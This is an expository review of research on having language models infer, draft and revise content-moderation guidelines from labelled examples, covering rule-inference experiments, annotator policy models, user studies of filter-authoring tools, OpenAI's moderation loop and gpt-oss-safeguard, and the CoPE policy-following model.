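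For 34 rules that combine features with words like "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 ended with a rule equivalent to the true one in 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian model. For rules that involve relations between objects, such as "same shape as a yellow object", GPT-4 found none of the true rules and the Bayesian model found 22.7%. When GPT-4 got one of the simpler rules wrong, its rule often still fitted most of the labels it had seen.

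| True rule | GPT-4's stated rule | Labels that the stated rule fits |
|---|---|---|
| Circle or blue | Blue, or a yellow or green circle | 100% |
| Circle and blue | Large and blue | 85% |
| Blue or small | Small triangle or rectangle | 70% |

The rule in the top row is correct, because the objects came in only three colours.

GPT-4 is an old model, so these scores are not evidence of what current models can infer. The Bayesian model also had an advantage because its developers supplied the logical terms it needed. But the results still show that a rule writer can describe its own decisions accurately and label new content well while having the wrong rule. GPT-4's labels matched its own stated rule 96.3% of the time on the simpler rules, and its accuracy towards the end of each task was 93.4%, about the same as people's.

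The examples were shapes such as blue circles, so a prior about harm cannot explain these mistakes. GPT-4 tended to write rules that strung together features of the objects already labelled "wudsy", and its final answers never used a relation between objects. Moderation rules are often relational, as when a forum bans insults to the person a comment replies to. A model with the same tendency might list insulting words instead.

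### Annotator Policy Models

The Annotator Policy Models of Oesterling and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, infer a labeler's criteria in three steps.

1. GPT-4o reads texts from BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot answers with safety labels, and lists the words and phrases relevant to safety. After merging similar entries, the researchers have a vocabulary of 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
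2. A program compares the meaning of each text with every concept and marks those that are present, about ten per text.
3. A simple statistical model learns to predict one labeler's decisions from the marks.

One version of the statistical model is a logistic regression,

probability of unsafe = σ(b + w₁c₁ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃), with every w ≥ 0,

where each c is 1 if its concept is present and 0 if not. The other version is a set of rules, each a combination of concepts, and a text is unsafe if any rule applies. In both versions a concept can only count towards "unsafe". This keeps out absurd rules, such as one that calls a text safe because it mentions food. It also means that the models cannot learn an exception, such as one for slurs quoted in news reports, unless the vocabulary separates quoted from unquoted slurs.

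The paper's abstract gives an accuracy above 80%, but the detailed results range from 71% to 91%, depending on the labeler, dataset and version. The rule-based version found between 47% and 88% of the texts that the labeler had called unsafe, so for some labelers it missed about half.

The researchers then tested whether the models reflected the labelers' actual criteria. They had GPT-4o label texts as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The model fitted to Alice's labels did not rely on weapons, and the one fitted to Bob's did not rely on drugs. In another test, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts behind a prediction. If those concepts were the labeler's reasons, the labeler should now consider the text safe. The fitted models and the labelers agreed on most of the edited texts, though some edits only added a disclaimer and left the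 dangerous content in place.

The labelers in the editing test were all language models. For people, the evidence comes from DICES, the collection of rated chatbot conversations mentioned earlier. The researchers fitted a model to each person's ratings and compared it with one fitted to experts' labels. Some people objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, although the experts considered such questions safe. Age groups also differed. When a user argued that the earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject, millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. No one asked these raters whether the inferred rules matched their own.

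GPT-4o supplied most of the concepts that the fitted model uses to describe the labelers' judgements, so a language model's prior can still influence the description even though the weights come from the labelers. If labelers object to a mocking tone and GPT-4o listed no such concept, the fitted model has to use whatever listed concept tends to occur alongside mockery. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on these concepts and suggest letting annotators propose their own.

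### Five checks on a model-written list

A team can test whether the examples improve the rules by also having the rule writer produce a list from only the category's name and a description of the task. The same classifying model then applies both lists. Suppose they lead to different decisions on 60 of 1,000 held-out comments. Each decision is either harmful or harmless, so exactly one list matches the label each time. If the list written from labels is right on 45 of the 60, overall accuracy rises by only three points, but the examples clearly improved the list. Chance would give about 30, with a standard deviation of about four. Liu, Yu and He ran a version of this check on unhealthy comments, and GPT-4o's best rule was no better with examples than without. Mittal's results are a reason to include a third run with no list.

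Reversing the labels of one subclass tests whether the rule writer will record a decision that differs from its own. A team might mark every comment about weapons as harmless, leave the other labels alone and request a new list. If the list does not exempt weapons, the rule writer has not recorded the reversed decision. If it does exempt them and the comments still get flagged, the classifying model has not followed the list. Decisions on other subjects should stay the same, which rules out the wholesale reversal that Findeis and colleagues' test allowed. The closest test on harm data is the one with Alice and Bob, but it recovered the difference with fitted models, not with a list written by a language model.

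An audit can **change the rule writer** by giving the same labelled examples to models from several companies while keeping the classifying model fixed. Where the resulting rules lead to different decisions, the labels alone did not determine the outcome. Each rule writer should also run more than once, because two lists from the same model may differ by chance. Cui and colleagues did part of this when they gave Claude Haiku guidelines from two Claude models, on datasets that included hate speech. Accuracy was nearly equal, but Haiku may still have flagged different comments under each set of guidelines.

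Comparing the list with a simple model fitted to the same labels can expose principles that the labels do not support. If the list prohibits mockery of religion but the fitted model gives religious content no weight, the principle may have come from the rule writer. It may also be a real rule about something rare, so someone should read the relevant comments before deleting the rule. If the fitted model predicts the labels much better than the list does, the list is missing a pattern. Oesterling and colleagues fitted such models to harm data but did not compare them with a list written by a language model.

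The remaining check is to **ask the labelers whether they endorse the list**. The people who rated the rules in *CHAIRO* were not asked this. Agreement alone would prove little, because people readily accept a plausible account of their decisions, so the team should mix in principles from the list written without examples and from another group's labels, and hide where each one came from. It should also show labelers the comments that each principle would flag or leave up. A labeler may reject a principle that predicts their decisions well, either because it misstates their reasons or because seeing it written down makes them disagree with how they decided.

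## What users and moderation teams do with such guidelines

Asking labellers whether they endorse a list of guidelines assumes that they know their own standard well enough to recognise it. Studies of people who build filters for comment sections suggest that many can judge a comment at once but struggle to describe what they object to. Some work out what they think only while labelling.

### Labelling, keyword rules and prompts compared

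In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates, to imagine that their YouTube videos on gun control had gone viral. Each person marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove" as a personal test set. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order.

- The labelling tool trained a simple statistical classifier on comments that the person marked.
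- The rule tool removed comments that matched lists of words and phrases.
- The prompting tool used GPT-4 to apply a description that the person wrote in ordinary language, with examples if they wished.

| Prompting compared with | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | −0.003 | +0.074 | +0.205 | +0.141 |
| Keyword rules | +0.001 | −0.023 | +0.232 | +0.105 |

Only the differences in recall and F1 were statistically significant. The average participant wanted to remove 35 of the 100 comments. For that person, the figures imply that prompting caught about seven more unwanted comments than labelling did. Since accuracy was the same, prompting would also have wrongly removed about seven more harmless ones.

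Prompting was also quick. People came within 5% of their best F1 in about five minutes and looked at 53 comments on average, compared with 133 when labelling and 127 when writing rules. After that they made little progress. Some pasted misclassified comments into their prompts, and others wrote lists of insults to stop GPT-4 from applying a description too broadly. Wang and colleagues found no clear favourite when they asked people which tool they would use in real life.

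### Why people without a definition preferred to label

Labelling appealed to participants who had clear reactions to individual comments but couldn't describe those reactions in general terms. To write a prompt, they had to put their reactions into words, see how GPT-4 interpreted the description and reword it. One participant trusted an algorithm more than themselves to find the trends because they lacked experience and time. Participants rated labelling as less frustrating and less mentally demanding than the other two methods.

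Among people who already had a definition, one wanted to remove calls for violence but could not find any to label, and another resented making dozens of small decisions to convey something they could have stated in a sentence. Those who wanted to avoid a particular event or topic preferred keywords.

Wang and colleagues suggest combining the methods, so that a person labels a few comments and a language model proposes the preferences behind them. The person would then only have to judge the model's sentences, which is easier than writing them. One participant worried that an algorithm learning from labels might remove anything about Texas if the unwanted comments all happened to mention it. With a written draft, the person could see such a rule and delete it.

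The labelling tool never showed the labels to a language model, so its low recall isn't evidence against this proposal. A bigger problem is that people who can't define their standard may also fail to notice when a draft misstates it, so they probably need to see which comments each proposed rule would remove.

### People revising a model's drafts

Three of the same researchers later built a tool of this kind, *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025). It starts with a short description and 20 labelled comments, mostly ones on which the model gave inconsistent answers. The model then drafts separate rules for what to catch and what to leave. To revise the filter, a person can pick one mistake and correct the model's explanation of it, choose a group of similar mistakes, or edit the description directly. The model proposes changes that each add or edit one rule, and the person chooses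 among them.

In a lab test, 16 students revised a filter three times with Promptimizer and also reviewed what ProTeGi produced from the same starting filter after three automatic rounds. All 16 preferred Promptimizer, finding its changes easier to understand and thinking they worked better. But on 100 comments that each student had labelled, accuracy was 63.8% with Promptimizer and 63.0% with ProTeGi.

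The published F1 scores, 0.756 and 0.749, are also nearly equal but seem to be wrong. F1 cannot exceed the midpoint between precision and recall, and the midpoint of Promptimizer's reported averages is 0.66. Either the table contains an error or its columns average over different participants.

Several students simply corrected the first mistake they saw, which may be why their involvement did not improve accuracy. The test also penalised students who changed their minds, because they had labelled the test comments before revising their filters. At least one student reversed some earlier labels during revision, which an automatic optimiser would not have done.

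The researchers then gave the tool to 10 YouTube creators for three weeks. The creators made 41 filters, 23 for moderation and 18 for finding comments worth reading, but nobody measured the filters' accuracy. One creator realised while labelling that he did not have "very clearly formed preferences". Filters did badly when a decision depended on the video or the surrounding thread. For example, one meant to catch personal attacks on a creator also caught insults between two commenters. Creators wanted closer control over filters that removed comments from public view than over those that only sorted comments for them.

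Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, found a measurable benefit from model assistance, but they compared it with unaided editing. Sixteen university students in South Korea wrote moderation policies for a campus forum and a restaurant review site, with up to 10 minutes for each. They had model assistance for one of the two policies.

1. The system invents comments that the current policy might handle wrongly.
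2. The person marks a wrong decision and gives a reason, which the model can suggest.
3. The system generates three similar comments for the person to label.
4. The model proposes a revision, and the person accepts it, edits it or writes another.
5. The system applies the new policy to every comment in the growing test set and shows the old and new results side by side.

For the other policy, students could edit the text and add their own test comments, but without help from the model. They then labelled 20 real posts. Average F1 was 0.69 with the full system and 0.56 without it. Policies written with the system's help more often included explicit exceptions or limits (13 of 16, compared with 9) and concrete examples (9, compared with 2).

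The students labelled those 20 posts after writing their policies, so any student who had adopted a standard suggested by the model would have scored well for doing so. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the suggested revisions from that of the extra test comments. In a simulation with fixed, artificial standards, one round of revision raised accuracy from 40.3% to 50.2% with reasons and similar cases, but only to 42.8% without them, which is some evidence that they help.

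The two lab studies suggest that editing guidelines with a model's help works better than editing them by hand, but that adding a person's guidance to automatic revision does not measurably improve the results. Both studies were small and used mostly students. One of Lee and Kahng's participants worried that some users would "give up on thinking for themselves" and accept whatever the model proposed.

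### OpenAI's loop and the models that followed

Companies had begun using models to revise policies before these studies appeared. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) is an early account of this practice. Policy experts first write a policy and use it to label a small set of examples, called a golden set. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the definitions and clarify the text. They repeat the process until they are satisfied.

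In OpenAI's loop, GPT-4 labels examples and explains its labels, but people write the policy and make every edit. They use the same golden set of human-labelled examples to guide the edits and to decide when to stop, so a good final score on it may partly reflect overfitting. ERGO and similar systems later automated the editing.

OpenAI describes the procedure and states that the loop shortens policy development from months to hours and makes labels more consistent, but it gives no data for either claim. It also warns that training may have introduced biases into the model's judgements and that people need to keep checking them.

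OpenAI later built an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding decisions that matched those of human experts applying a policy. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models based on the same approach. They take a policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with their reasoning. The team using them supplies the policy, which could be one that another model drafted from labelled examples.

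The figures below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the first test, a model received several policies at once and got credit for an item only if it judged that item correctly under every policy.

| Model | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
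| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A model that scores 46.3% can still usually be right about any single policy. With five policies and independent errors, for example, that score would correspond to about 86% accuracy per policy (0.857⁵ ≈ 0.46). OpenAI does not give the number of policies.

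The extra training added 12 to 14 points on this internal test but only about 3 to 4 points on the two public datasets. The internal policies and examples are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resemble the training material.

OpenAI acknowledges that the models are too slow and expensive to run on everything a platform hosts. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, its own systems use small, fast classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner to review. Even so, safety reasoning has accounted for as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches.

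The technical report also warns that the models' reasoning can include language that does not reflect the policy they were given. This matters for the 2023 loop because experts edit the policy after reading the model's reasons. If the stated reason is an ambiguous definition, the experts can test that explanation by clarifying the definition and running the example again.

There is still little independent evidence about models that read a supplied policy. *SafePyramid* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for them, describes systematic evaluation as largely unexplored. Majumdar and colleagues included one specialised safety model, Meta's Llama Guard, in their tests on Bluesky posts. Its F1 on random posts was 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. A model designed to classify unsafe content may therefore be worse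 than a general one at following someone else's guidelines.

Their study also suggests that much of a long policy may go unused. They asked models to quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported each verdict on 1,000 posts the platform had already moderated. Two open-weight models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, each cited only about half of the 177 rules, though a rule that no model cited may still cover something rare. When gemma4 called a post rude and qwen3.5 called it safe, gemma4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions. A team could use such differences to find where its guidelines don't specify which rule takes precedence.

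### CoPE and its contradictory training policies

In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) draw on experience at OpenAI and Meta to advise on writing policies for models. They recommend headings and lists, a definition for every important term, and small categories, with exclusions listed before inclusions. They also suggest moving a category higher in the document if missing its content would be especially serious, because the model will then assign more content to it.

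Willner and Chakrabarti report no measurements for their advice. Other experiments support parts of it. In Palla and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini was most accurate with a bulleted policy. Weng and colleagues found that moving exceptions to the front changed verdicts, but they did not find that it made them more accurate. Willner and Chakrabarti concede that the resulting documents can be burdensome to maintain and so repetitive that people find them hard to read, which is a problem if a person has to approve the text.

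In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) later built a model specifically for applying policies by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 9B on many policies that contradict one another. The same comment might violate one hate speech policy and be acceptable under another, so a model that relied on its own idea of hate speech would get many answers wrong. They produced the policies and labels in four steps.

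1. A person writes a policy, and Claude 3 Opus rewrites it in different words while keeping the meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same texts under both wordings.
3. People review only the texts whose two labels differ and choose the label that better fits the original wording.
4. They clarify the policy in light of those cases and repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

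The team then wrote four stricter or more permissive versions of each policy. For some subjects, it also made small changes to each version, such as removing one protected group, which gave 15 to 25 policies per subject.

Comparing two wordings of a rule takes little work and can reveal ambiguity, and a team could do this with guidelines that a model has drafted. It misses errors that both wordings share. If GPT-4's prior leads it to the same wrong label twice, nobody reviews the text and the label enters the training data as correct. The procedure measures how consistently one model labels texts under two wordings, although the paper describes the 0.9 threshold as agreement among human readers.

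On texts and policy versions kept out of training, CoPE's F1 was between 0.88 and 0.91 for hate speech, toxicity, sexual content and self-harm. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored between 0.75 and 0.88. On harassment, CoPE scored 0.73 and GPT-4o scored 0.30. Both scored 0.84 on Ethos, a dataset that other researchers had labelled. The paper lists violent threats and drug sales among the subjects tested, but its results section has no figures for them.

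These results show that a small model can apply new variations of policies like those it trained on. Chakrabarti and colleagues go further and claim "true policy interpretation", but they did not train a comparison model without the contradictory policies. The held-out policies also came from the same team and shared a format with the training policies. A stricter test would be to delete a rule from an unfamiliar policy and check whether CoPE stops enforcing it. Both lead authors work at Zentropi, the company that released the model, so their predictions about faster policy changes and more varied online communities are also claims about their own product.

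### A routine for revising guidelines

No study has tested a complete routine for maintaining model-written guidelines, but the evidence supports several parts of one.

The model can draft changes, but the person responsible for the policy should approve them, because many revisions settle policy questions, such as whether a forum protects people who are not members. The lab test of Promptimizer gives no reason to expect that this approval will make the guidelines more accurate. The approver should see each proposed rule next to the posts whose outcome it would change, and be free to accept, edit or reject it. Judging those posts before reading the model's suggestion would reduce the risk of simply agreeing with it. Considering one rule at a time makes it easier to tell which rule caused a change. Lee and Kahng studied people working alone and leave open how a team should settle disagreements.

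After each change, the team should rerun four groups of examples:

- the post that prompted the change, with a few similar ones on either side of the new rule
- every earlier test case, including those the model classified correctly
- the golden set
- a random sample of recent posts

The random sample is necessary because a test set built from failures contains a far higher share of difficult cases than real traffic. In Lee and Kahng's study, participants had marked the model wrong at least once on 52% of the test comments created with the full system. If the change alters what the policy means, people must first relabel the affected examples, or the model will be marked wrong for following the new rule. The team should also keep some labelled examples out of this cycle and use them only occasionally, to check for overfitting. Changing the classifying model also requires a full rerun.

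Lee and Kahng's system saves each version of the policy with its accuracy on the test set. A moderation team also needs to record which way each version errs and the reason for each change. An invented entry for the cooking forum might look like this.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Version | 7, proposed to replace 6 |
| Change | Add "Do not flag insults to people outside the forum." |
| Reason | The model flagged "The judge on last night's baking show is a clown", which labelers had marked harmless. |
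| Author and approver | Drafted by the rule writer; awaiting the lead moderator's decision |
| Classifying model | Name, version and settings |
| Results on 300 test comments | False positives fell from 21 to 14; false negatives rose from 9 to 10. |
| Changed decisions | Eight, all from flagged to not flagged |

The new rule corrects seven decisions and introduces one error, so an automatic optimiser would keep it. The error is a false negative, a comment that insults a member's mother, who does not use the forum. The lead moderator may regard the insult as an attack on the member and ask for an exception covering members' families.

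The record should keep both rejected and approved wording. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang note that the model in their tool had no information about which revisions had already failed. Adding rejected drafts and the reasons for rejection to the rule-writing model's prompt could stop it from proposing the same rule again.
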